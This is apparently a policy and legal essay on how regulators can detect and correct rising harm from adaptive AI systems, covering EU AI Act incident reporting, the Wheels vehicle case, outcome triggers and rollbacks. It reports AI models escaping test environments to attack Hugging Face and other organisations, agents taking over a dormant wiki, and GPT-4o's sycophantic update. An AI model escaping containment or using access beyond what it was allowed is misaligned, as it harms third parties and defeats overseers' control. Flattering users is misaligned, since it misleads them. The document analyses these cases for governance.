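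Under the crash order, the duty to report depends on timing rather than cause. A company must report a crash even if a human driver ran into the back of its stationary robotaxi. Many reports therefore cover crashes for which the automated system was not to blame, but companies can't delay a report by arguing about fault, and investigators can sort the reports later. The rule works because crashes are obvious and fairly rare. The same rule for hiring would require a report on every rejection. The order doesn't collect mileage, so its reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

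Article 88, on trend reporting, comes closest to an outcome trigger, a rule that requires action when a harm rate or pattern is reached, whatever its cause. Suppose the documentation for a heart monitor predicts 10 false alarms per 1,000 days of use. Over 20,000 days, the manufacturer would expect 200 false alarms, but it counts 250. Chance alone would produce 250 or more in fewer than one in 1,000 such periods. If the false alarms could lead to unacceptable risks, for example because nurses start to ignore the monitor, the manufacturer must report the rise. This duty applies even if the manufacturer finds no faulty monitor and no single false alarm is serious.

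The weakness of this rule is that the manufacturer chooses the expected frequency, the statistical method and the observation period in its own monitoring plan. If it had predicted 12 false alarms per 1,000 days, it would have expected 240 over 20,000 days, and a count of 250 would not have been significant. Revising the expected frequency after each update could also hide a rise. A trend rule for adaptive systems would therefore need to make manufacturers fix that frequency before release and let an authority review it.

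### The Hugging Face incident

The dispute over a July 2026 attack shows that these duties can be uncertain even when the victim and date of a harm are known. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced an unusually automated attack on its systems on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July and reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

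The relevant EU duty is in Article 55(1)(c), which covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports. Article 73 doesn't apply because the models weren't high-risk systems on the market.

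Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta argue that the Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover it, because nobody died or was injured, critical infrastructure kept running, and the incident did not infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

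A second disagreement is whether the Act covers an attack that began in an internal test, since the Act exempts research. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incident could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument for applying the Act is strongest once a model reaches someone else's computers, because the people at risk are then not taking part in the research. But the text does not make that distinction, and no court has ruled on it.

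In October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission evidently can't rely on the reports it receives to count incidents, since it had to ask for the number. In early December a spokesperson said that the Commission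 was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

OpenAI also reported a less dramatic incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that this met the legal definition either, and notes that the Commission did not disclose when the report arrived or which article it was filed under. Hennis suggests that the code of practice makes it easier to report doubtful cases. Its signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and they must also take account of near misses, which the Act never mentions. The statement about wrongdoing is useful for emergent harm, because a provider that reports a worrying pattern early will rarely know whether it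 was at fault.

### Who notices incidents first

Article 73's deadlines start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident, so they have little effect if neither is looking for incidents. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure how often companies find problems themselves. They took 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, limited them to 2020 to 2026, and removed cases such as scams, misinformation and copyright disputes. They then used software to search the remaining 480 for evidence that someone had done what the AI Act and two other sets of rules describe.

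| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Someone outside detected the incident, such as a journalist, user, researcher or regulator | 95.0% of 480 |
| No public evidence of monitoring of the kind Article 72 requires | 77.1% of 480 |
| No evidence of a report to an authority | 82.9% of incidents where Article 73 would be relevant |
| The system was recalled, suspended or removed, mostly after the harm | 57.5% of 480 |

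These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The software searched for keywords in reports of each incident, and the researchers did not compare its results with experts' judgements. A company may monitor its system carefully without any journalist mentioning it. The database also contains public failures, so it would seldom include a problem that a company found and fixed quietly. That alone could explain much of the 95%. The AI Act's duties to monitor high-risk systems and report their incidents mostly did not yet apply, so an incident that the study labels "non-compliant" usually involved no breach of the Act.

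Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on comparing incidents detected by companies with those detected by outsiders. Among incidents that companies detected, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% among those that outsiders detected. The researchers warn that companies detected only 24 of the incidents and that these companies may have been better run in general. A more basic problem is that the coding scheme used the way an incident was detected as part of the evidence of monitoring. A company that found its own incident was therefore likely to count as having monitored, which may explain much of the gap.

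The study shows that outsiders found 456 incidents bad enough to attract public attention, so a reporting system needs a way for outsiders to start the process. Under the AI Act, people can complain to an authority, and the AI Office may use its powers after a complaint even before it opens an investigation. If the authority passes a complaint on to the provider, the provider would also find it hard to claim that it was unaware of the incident.

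### Harm spread thinly over many people

Neither complaints nor incident reports work well when no single harm stands out. The hiring tool wrongly rejected 12,000 applicants, 2,000 more than it would have if its performance had not declined. Each of the 12,000 therefore has a one-in-six chance of having been rejected because of the decline. An employer or provider that reviewed the rejections one at a time could truthfully conclude that each was probably unrelated to the decline, even though the decline caused 2,000 of them.

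The same arithmetic applies to deaths. Suppose a national service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls, and 1,000 people a year die while waiting for an ambulance. After a year of updates, the figure is 1,200, although the number and kinds of calls have not changed. A rise of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance, yet each death has only a one-in-six chance of being due to the system's decline. If the test for reporting is applied to each death separately, the provider might report none of them. If the provider reported every death it suspected, the authority would receive 1,200 reports with no indication of which 200 were due to the decline.

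If the rate of harm rises a little every month, there is also no day on which the provider clearly becomes aware of an incident, so the 15-day reporting period has no clear start. An authority could treat the day the rate crosses an alarm limit in the monitoring plan as the day the provider became aware.

The Commission could deal with part of this problem in its final guidance. A footnote in the draft states that judgements of seriousness should generally consider the scale of the harm. Another quotes the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which includes a "series of events", and the Commission says it wants to align with the OECD where it can. The guidance could therefore state that harms from the same malfunction count together, and that the causal test applies to the increase in their number. The ambulance service's extra deaths would then be one serious incident, which would have to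 be reported within ten days of the first suspicion.

This would not help the rejected applicants unless the tool discriminated against them, because losing a chance at a job is not one of the Act's four harms. Covering them would require changing the law, for example by adding a trend rule like Article 88 for high-risk systems. The hiring tool's provider would then have to report that it had found 12,000 wrongful rejections when it had expected 10,000.

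## Deciding to act when no defect has been found

An authority that received such a report would have evidence of harm but would not have identified a faulty part. It could order a change only if the law let it act on the harm itself. American vehicle law, the AI Act, European medicines law and American employment law all allow this to some extent, but each requires proof of something else in place of a defect.

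### Broken wheels with no agreed cause

In the first half of the 1960s, General Motors (GM) fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with a three-piece wheel, and some of these wheels broke suddenly on the road. Federal road safety officials suspected a manufacturing fault. GM said that owners were overloading the trucks, often with camper bodies. In 1970 the government sued to make GM notify owners of a defect. The dispute reached the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled on it in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975). Lawyers call this the Wheels case.

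The government had sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 broken wheels. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 by contacting every owner on its list of reported failures. GM had fitted about 810,000 of the wheels, so even the higher figure was about one wheel in 540.

The D.C. Circuit held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. The government doesn't have to find an engineering fault; it can rely entirely on the part's performance record. Normal operation includes any overloading or poor maintenance that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but failures from ordinary wear don't count. The court rejected both the trial judge's ruling that a large number of failures was a defect "regardless of the cause" and GM's argument that only failures in trucks loaded within its specifications should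 count.

If a part should last as long as the vehicle, a significant number of failures shifts the burden of proof to the manufacturer. GM then had to prove that owners had abused the trucks in ways it could not have foreseen. Without this shift, the government would have had to prove that none of the broken wheels had ever carried an extreme load. Some of the owners' statements described heavily overloaded trucks, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the wheels were defective.

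The court did not set a specific number of failures that counts as "significant". The number must be more than trivial, and the judge should consider the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and how much safety depends on the part. The government must also show that the failures create an unreasonable risk of accidents, and nobody disputed that collapsing wheels do. The court did not apply the stricter rules for damages claims because Congress had passed this law to prevent accidents rather than compensate victims.

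In non-binding guidance, NHTSA (2016) applied the Wheels test to vehicle software, including updates and fully self-driving systems. If the agency doesn't know why a system fails, it relies on the performance record. It must still show that the problem is likely to contribute to a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths, though a tiny number can be enough for very dangerous failures.

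That prediction is harder for an adaptive system. Each broken wheel was evidence about every other wheel of the same type. But if a self-driving system has had ten updates since its crashes, its crash record comes from versions no longer in use, and NHTSA would probably have to show that the current version still carries the risk.

A count of failures is also weaker evidence when all products of a kind sometimes fail in the same way. The government later accused GM's X-cars of locking their wheels under braking, but any car can skid. The D.D.C.'s trial ruling in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) restated the Wheels rule as a presumption that the manufacturer can rebut. NHTSA cites the D.C. Circuit's decision on appeal, *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), for the principle that a finding may depend on how often comparable vehicles fail. Most AI harms resemble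 skids more than broken wheels. Every hiring tool wrongly rejects some people, so an authority needs to know how many a comparable tool would wrongly reject.

### Systems that comply and are still dangerous

The AI Act lets an authority act without proving either a defect or a breach of the Act. Under Article 79, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, an authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, a high-risk system may pass this evaluation and still endanger health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. In that case, the authority must require the provider or another responsible company to remove the risk, and may set a deadline. The provider has to correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. The Commission then decides whether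 the order was justified.

The authority still has to prove a risk in the legal sense. The Act's definition of risk comes from the EU's general law on product checks. That definition covers only potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose and foreseeable use. The authority therefore needs a benchmark, such as the system's earlier rate of harm or the rate for a similar product.

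Suppose the hiring tool's provider had declared that the tool might wrongly reject up to 15% of qualified applicants. A rise from 10% to 12% would then be within the declared rate, and the tool might comply fully. Article 82 would apply only if 2,000 extra rejections, spread evenly across all groups, endanger one of the interests it protects. One of those interests, "other aspects of public interest protection", is broader than the four harms that count as serious incidents, but no court has decided how far it extends.

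A provider that updates its system frequently will have replaced a version long before an authority can finish a three-month evaluation of it. Article 82 partly addresses this by requiring the provider to ensure that the system "no longer presents that risk". An authority could order the provider to keep wrongful rejections below 11%, an order that would apply to every later version, whereas an order to repair one particular version would be obsolete within hours.

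Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, so on the Commission's reading of the postponed dates, no authority can use it before December 2027.

### Weighing harm against benefit

European medicines law also considers benefits. *Article 116* of the EU's medicines directive, as it stood at the end of 2020, requires authorities to suspend, revoke or vary a medicine's authorisation if the medicine is harmful, doesn't work, has risks that outweigh its benefits, or doesn't contain what the manufacturer declared. Only the last of these grounds resembles a manufacturing defect. If public health requires urgent action, a country can also suspend a medicine until the authorities reach a final decision.

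Under this test, a rise in harm does not by itself justify action. Doctors may accept severe side effects from a drug that treats a fatal cancer, but not from one that treats hay fever. Regulators restricted Pandemrix by age because the balance of benefit and harm was worse for young people. An authority applying this test to an AI system would need to know how much good the system does, preferably in the same units as the harm. Few of the monitoring rules described earlier require providers to measure this.

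### Discrimination without a discriminator

American employment law has dealt with harmful outcomes in hiring for more than 50 years. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. The requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and were not significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held them unlawful without finding that the company intended to discriminate, which lawyers call disparate-impact liability.

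Congress later put the rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Applicants must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, sex, religion or another protected characteristic. The employer can respond that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win if the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

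One version of the hiring tool came to reject 20% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. The statute refers to a practice, not a flaw within one, so if using the tool counts as a single practice, the women don't have to identify the update that changed it. The frozen copy of the original tool shows that learning caused the gap, and it may also serve as the alternative. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that this approach suits AI systems whose inner workings nobody can see, because it tests for unfairness in their effects.

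The federal government now takes a much narrower view. On 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sent an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the EEOC's hiring guidelines are unconstitutional because they impose liability for effects alone. On its reading, effects matter only when they suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer just as well, including on cost.

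Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC has also voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records. The opinion does not bind the courts, and applicants can still bring their own claims. But a court that adopted the opinion's reasoning could rule against the women if the updated tool was even slightly better than the frozen copy at finding good employees.

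The table compares what each law requires in place of a defect.

| Law | What someone must still prove | How the company can respond |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law, after Wheels | A significant number of failures not due to age or wear, and an unreasonable risk of accidents | Prove that owners abused the vehicle in ways nobody could foresee |
| AI Act, Article 82 | A risk beyond what is acceptable, from a high-risk system that complies with the Act | Show that the risk is acceptable, or remove it |
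| EU medicines law, Article 116 | For the benefit-risk ground, that the risks outweigh the benefits | Show larger benefits or smaller risks |
| US employment law, Title VII | A practice that causes a disparity between protected groups | Show that the practice is related to the job and necessary; applicants can then offer an equally effective alternative |

An authority can therefore require a change without finding a defect, but only where a particular law allows it. None of the four laws would clearly cover a hiring tool that became equally worse for everyone.

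### A decision with 32 harms

An authority with the legal power to act still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose people use an AI system a million times a month and it normally causes 20 serious harms in that time. One month it causes 32, and nobody can find a fault. The authority can pause the system for a month or wait for more data.

If the underlying rate were still 20, chance alone would produce 32 or more harms in about 0.8% of months. To turn this into a probability that the rate has risen, the authority also needs a starting belief from before it saw the figures. Suppose the records of similar systems suggest a 10% chance that the rate had risen to 32. The likelihood ratio compares how well the two rates explain a count of exactly 32:

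(32/20)³² × e⁻¹² ≈ 21

The count is about 21 times as likely if the rate has risen to 32 as if it is still 20. The odds of a rise were 1 to 9 beforehand, so they are now 21 to 9, or a probability of about 70%.

Waiting a month will allow about 12 extra harms if the rate has risen and none if it hasn't. The probability that it has risen is 0.7, so the expected number is 0.7 × 12, or about 8.4.

Pausing the system can also increase harm, because the system may prevent harms as well as cause them. The net harm from a month's pause can be measured as the number of harms the system would prevent in that month, minus the 20 it normally causes. If it normally prevents 23, for example, the pause results in 3 more harms. The authority should pause the system if the expected extra harms from waiting exceed this number.

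| Belief in a rise beforehand | Belief after seeing 32 harms | Expected extra harms from waiting | If a pause costs 3 | If a pause costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 2.1 | Wait | Wait |
| 5% | 52% | 6.3 | Pause | Wait |
| 10% | 70% | 8.4 | Pause | Wait |
| 25% | 87% | 10.5 | Pause | Pause |
| 50% | 95% | 11.5 | Pause | Pause |

Two officials with the same data could reasonably disagree, since much depends on their starting beliefs. A provider can narrow the disagreement by recording how often its earlier updates raised the rate of harm. A major update just before the rise in harm would justify a higher starting belief than a month with no changes.

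The calculation somewhat favors a pause because it compares 20 only with 32, the rate that fits the count best. If the likely rise was to 26, the probability of a rise goes from the same starting 10% to 55%, and waiting leads to only 3.3 expected extra harms. Harms may also come in clusters. If each failure injures two people, the authority has seen 16 failures when it expected 10, which would happen by chance about 4.9% of the time. The probability of a rise is then 34% rather than 70%.

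Waiting does provide information. In the original example, a second month with 32 harms would raise the probability from 70% to 98%, while a month with 20 would cut it to 15%. If a full pause is too disruptive, the authority could order a less disruptive step in the meantime, such as stopping further learning. Stopping learning would not undo a rise that has already happened, but it could prevent another and would make the second month's data easier to interpret.

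### Objections to acting on outcomes

An authority that frequently checks many systems will see many false alarms. If it monitored 100 systems like this one every month and none of them changed, about ten a year would reach 32 harms in a month by chance. It could require two such months in a row before raising an alarm, which would reduce false alarms to about one every 13 years. But a system whose rate had risen to 32 a month would trigger that alarm only about 27% of the time in any two months. The betting tests described earlier handle repeated checks better, but no test is likely to remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed increases in harm, so the response to a first alarm should be limited enough to be justified even when the alarm is false.

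Some harm is also unavoidable. A hospital's figures may worsen because a flu epidemic brings in sicker patients, and a system that helps with dangerous decisions will sometimes be involved when they go wrong. The D.C. Circuit recognised this in Wheels, noting that manufacturers don't have to design vehicles that never fail. An outcome trigger should therefore compare the system with something exposed to the same conditions, such as its frozen copy. Even if both do equally badly, the provider may be able to reduce the harm. Ordering it to do so need not imply that it did anything wrong, but a fine should depend on something the provider could have avoided.

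Companies can also complain that they had no fair notice of what the law required. This complaint is reasonable under the Wheels test, since a manufacturer can't know in advance how many failures a judge will consider significant. The Office of Legal Counsel similarly argues that an employer can't justify a hiring practice until someone identifies it. A numerical trigger gives better notice than either test if the provider and the authority agree on it before release. The authority can also use the order itself as notice and penalise the provider only for ignoring it.

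Users partly control the outcomes, as GM argued about owners who overloaded its trucks. The court made the manufacturer responsible for misuse it could foresee, and plenty of evidence showed that GM could have foreseen some overloading. A plate on each truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although the limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. One of GM's brochures showed a truck carrying a large camper and towing a boat. The court contrasted such overloading with loading a truck to 12,000 pounds, which GM could not have expected.

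The same distinction works fairly well for adaptive systems. Recruiters' bias and nurses' habit of ignoring frequent alarms are foreseeable, so harm from them should count towards a trigger. If a group of users deliberately trained a system to cause harm by a method nobody had seen before, the provider could try to prove that this had happened and have those cases excluded. The provider would still have to respond once it knew about the method, because the next such attack would be foreseeable.

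A harder problem is that companies may improve their figures in ways that hurt people. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to liability for effects mainly because it can push employers to make decisions based on race. Its example is New Haven, which discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others, and lost at the Supreme Court in 2009. Similar pressure could arise wherever a law sets a target. For example, the provider of a hospital's AI system could lower its rate of missed emergencies by refusing to cover the sickest wards. An authority can reduce this risk by also tracking what happens to the people a system stops serving, but it has to think of them in advance.

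### A duty to succeed or a duty to respond

These objections are stronger against some duties than others. Suppose the law required the provider in the worked example to cause no more than 25 serious harms a month. If the average stayed at 20 a month, the provider would break the law by chance in about one month in nine, without having done anything differently. It could protect itself only by aiming for a much lower rate, which might be impossible, or by withdrawing a useful system.

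The law could instead use the same figure to trigger a duty to investigate and reduce harm. If the alarm were false, the provider would check its data, find nothing and lose some staff time. If the alarm were real, the provider could not escape the duty by saying it had found no defect. The provider would break the law by failing to respond, which it can control, whereas it can't fully control the number of harms.

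A provider with only a duty to respond could investigate indefinitely, so the trigger needs deadlines and a default. For example, the provider might have a week to confirm the figures and a month to reduce the harm or show that the cause lies outside the system. If it did neither, it would have to restrict the system until it could. The burden of proof would then shift much as it did in Wheels, and users would not have to bear the risk while experts argued about the cause.

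Trend reporting for medical devices already requires manufacturers to tell authorities about certain rises in harm. A duty to respond would add an obligation to act on them. Article 82 goes further by requiring the provider to remove the unacceptable risk once an authority has issued an order. This stricter duty is easier to defend after an order because the authority has examined the evidence and the provider knows exactly what it has to achieve.

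### Where an outcome trigger can work

A trigger for action is workable only if someone can observe the harm, count exposure and say in advance how much harm to expect. There must also be enough cases to detect a meaningful increase in harm, a step that would reduce the harm without unacceptable drawbacks, and an authority with the power to order that step. A hospital alert system meets these conditions much better than a companion chatbot, which acts as a user's friend or romantic partner.

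| Condition | Hospital alert system | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observes the harm | Patient records show emergencies that no alert preceded | The provider sees conversations but rarely learns what happened afterwards |
| Exposure is countable | Hospitals count admissions | The provider counts users and conversations |
| The expected rate is known | Earlier records and a frozen copy supply one | Users may differ from other people in ways nobody has measured |
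| There are enough cases | Yes, if hospitals pool their data | Yes for harmful replies, but not for deaths |
| A step could reduce the harm | The hospital can return to an earlier version | The provider can restrict the chatbot, but some users may lose support they rely on |
| An authority can order it | Yes, if the system is a medical device | Doubtful under the AI Act |

Suppose 40 hospitals use a system that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. Together they admit 50,000 patients a month, and an average of 50 patients a month have an emergency without any warning. A trigger set at 67 missed emergencies a month would go off by chance about once every six or seven years. If the average rose to 70, the trigger would go off in about two months out of three. A single hospital would expect only one or two missed emergencies a month, so it could not detect the rise on its own.

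The hospitals should measure missed emergencies per admission rather than as a share of all emergencies. That share could rise only because nurses got better at preventing the emergencies the system predicted.

If the system reaches the trigger, it would be sensible to order the return of the version that missed 50 emergencies a month, rather than switch the system off. The current version misses 70, but if nurses working without it would miss 90, it is still saving lives and its benefits exceed its risks. A medicines regulator can similarly vary an authorisation without revoking it.

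The worst outcome for the companion chatbot is a user's suicide. If it has a million users and they die by suicide at about the American average of 14 per 100,000 a year, there will be roughly 140 deaths a year even if the chatbot has no effect. If the chatbot increased that number by 10%, the provider would need almost six years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, even if it learned of every death and knew exactly how many to expect. In practice it would know neither, so a trigger based on deaths would be useless even for a harm this serious.

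A trigger based on the chatbot's replies is more practical. Each month, reviewers could judge a random sample of 1,000 conversations in which users mentioned suicide or self-harm, with the users' consent. If they normally found 50 harmful replies, a count of 67 or more would occur by chance in about 1% of months. The trigger would measure behaviour that probably leads to harm rather than harm itself, so researchers would need to check separately whether such replies lead to harm. The sample should include conversations that the chatbot cut short, because otherwise a provider could improve its figures by making the chatbot abandon users in crisis.

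Companion chatbots also adapt to their users, and a user in despair may gradually lead one to agree with them. A provider can foresee this in a product meant to form close relationships, so it should not be able to exclude those conversations as misuse.

A companion chatbot is not generally a high-risk system under the AI Act, so Article 82 does not apply to it. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu limits the Act's procedure for risky systems to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and those that break transparency rules. Under another recital on the same site, authorities may act on "all AI systems when they present a risk", but only in accordance with the Act, which seems to impose the same limits. If a chatbot tells users that it is an AI and avoids the prohibited practices, an authority would have difficulty using the Act to order a correction, even if the trigger had been met several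 months in a row. The authority would have to rely on other laws, such as consumer protection law, or ask legislators for a new power.

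## Choosing a correction and checking that it worked

An order to correct a system only helps if someone can find a change that works. If nobody knows why the hiring tool's wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 12%, its provider can't repair the cause. But it can still find out which version, group of users or component the harm is associated with and remove it, much as an electrician switches off circuits one by one until the fuse stops blowing.

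Looking for the cause first can prolong the harm. At 2,000 extra rejections a year, or about 38 a week, more than 300 would occur during a two-month investigation. It is usually better to save a copy of the system for investigators, reduce the harm by the quickest acceptable means, and then look for the cause.

### What a provider has to know before it acts

The table lists seven corrections, starting with those that require the least knowledge of the cause. The times are rough estimates for a provider that runs the system on its own servers.

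| Correction | Time needed | Can the provider undo it? | What it must know first | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop learning | Minutes | Yes | Only that the harm may be growing | Almost always, as a first step |
| Withdraw the system | Hours | Yes, but users may have left | That the harm outweighs the benefit | Nothing milder reduces the harm enough |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours to days | Yes, if it saved the current version | Which version was safer | The harm appeared after an update |
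| Restrict users or uses | Hours to days | Yes | Where, when or for whom the harm occurs | The harm is concentrated in a few situations |
| Warn users | Hours | Not fully, since people remember warnings | Who is at risk and what they can do | Users can protect themselves |
| Add a filter or human check | Days to weeks | Yes | What a harmful output looks like | Someone can recognise the harm case by case |
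| Retrain | Days to months | Yes, if it saved the old version | What taught the system the behaviour, or which data are free of it | The other steps cost too much to keep in place |

Stopping the hiring tool from learning would prevent further decline but leave wrongful rejections at 12%. A warning would not help applicants, who can't choose which tool an employer uses. A filter would not help much either, because a wrongful rejection looks like a correct one. A filter could work well for the medical practice's assistant, though, since software can check whether a reply contains another patient's details.

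In April 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, restricted its cars after finding that they could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While a permanent remedy was still in development (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo tightened the limits on the weather in which its cars could drive and updated their maps. It could act before it had a repair, but it needed to know where the cars went wrong.

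### The flattering update of April 2025

In a well-documented case, OpenAI corrected GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, before it could explain what had gone wrong. The problem arose from an update that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for AI that single-mindedly pursues human approval. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

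OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For the update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data.

Before release, the model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff also talk to each new model, in what they call "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. With only these impressions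 as grounds for holding back the update, OpenAI released it because users had liked the model. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a more complete correction, restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

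OpenAI explained the problem afterwards, and changed its explanation within days. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, it gave what it called an early assessment: several changes that had each looked beneficial may have done harm together. It believed the changes as a whole had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

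Suppose, for example, that training scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and that each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4 points. With one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.6 points lower, and with two it scores 0.2 lower. With all three it scores 0.2 higher, and training starts to favour it. Testing each change alone would reveal no problem. Removing any one of them would stop the harm, so no single change can be called *the* cause. Only one of the changes OpenAI named was a new reward, so the real process was probably more complicated.

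Finding such a combination can take many tests. If each change can be either kept or removed, three changes give eight combinations and ten give 1,024. Restoring the old version needs no diagnosis because it removes all the changes at once, but it also discards those that were harmless and useful.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B figures look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try models earlier and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. These are sensible responses, but neither post gives a measure of sycophancy before and after the rollback, so outsiders can't check how much it helped. The high failure rates that PersistBench found in 2026 suggest that the wider problem remains.

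### When going back does not help

OpenAI had a working version that people had been using a week earlier, but a provider whose system declined slowly may have no obvious version to return to. If the harm had come in a single step, the provider could test the middle version of the past year, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. Eleven tests would be enough for 1,750 versions. A slow decline has no such step to find, and the further back the provider goes, the more later improvements it loses, including fixes for other harms.

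Restoring a model's earlier weights leaves its stored memories in place. Suppose a flattering version tells a user that his business plan is brilliant, and stores a note that he is leaving his job because the plan is sound. The restored model will retrieve that note and may treat the plan's soundness as fact. OpenAI reported that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A provider can prepare by labelling every memory with the version that wrote it. After a rollback, it can set aside the notes the flattering version wrote and ask users which ones to keep, because some may record accurate and important facts, such as an allergy.

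A rollback also cannot undo what people have already done on the system's advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. A harm that affected only 1 in 100,000 of them would have reached 5,000 people, who would have needed a warning or other help as well as a better model.

Some users may have come to depend on the new behaviour. The people who tried OpenAI's update before release liked it, and in a companion chatbot a sudden change of personality could itself cause distress. If hospital staff have reset their ward alarms to suit a recalibrated risk score, restoring the old score will make the alarms wrong again. Before reversing an update, the provider should therefore ask deployers what they have changed since it took effect.

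Conditions may also have changed since the old version was in use. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency department records from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on records from 2018 to 2023. Without updates, the model still ranked patients well by their chance of admission, with an average AUROC of 0.875 compared with 0.860 in the training data. But its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from almost zero to about 7.4. A hospital that restored such a model and checked only its ranking might therefore run short of beds.

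### When retraining makes matters worse

Retraining is the usual remedy for an ageing model. In the same simulation, a model retrained every six months was right about 85.9% of patients, compared with 83.0% for the frozen version. Retraining every three months did no better, at 85.7%.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues found the opposite in another simulation, based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American hospital systems. In it, a hospital used a model to predict which patients would die, acted on its warnings, and then retrained it on the resulting records. After one round of retraining, the model had lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients it correctly leaves unflagged, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A model that had correctly cleared 800 of 1,000 survivors would then clear between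 488 and 728, and its false alarms would rise from 200 to between 272 and 512.

The results may differ because, in the admissions study, the model retrained on old records that its predictions could not have affected. In Vaid's simulation, patients saved by a warning entered the records as survivors, so the predictions did affect the retraining data and set off the feedback loop described earlier. Retraining can thus help when conditions have changed for reasons unrelated to the model, but can do harm when the model caused the change. Both studies are simulations, and the size of the loss in Vaid's work depends on assumptions about how often doctors act on a warning and how well their treatment works.

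Buying a new model may not solve the problem. When the simulated hospital used a model that predicted kidney injury and then trained a new one to predict death, the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because its training records already contained the effects of the first model's warnings. Vaid recommends in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected. A hospital could then leave those patients out of the training data, or give more weight to a randomly chosen group treated without predictions. But leaving out everyone the model flagged would create a new bias, because few very ill patients would remain.

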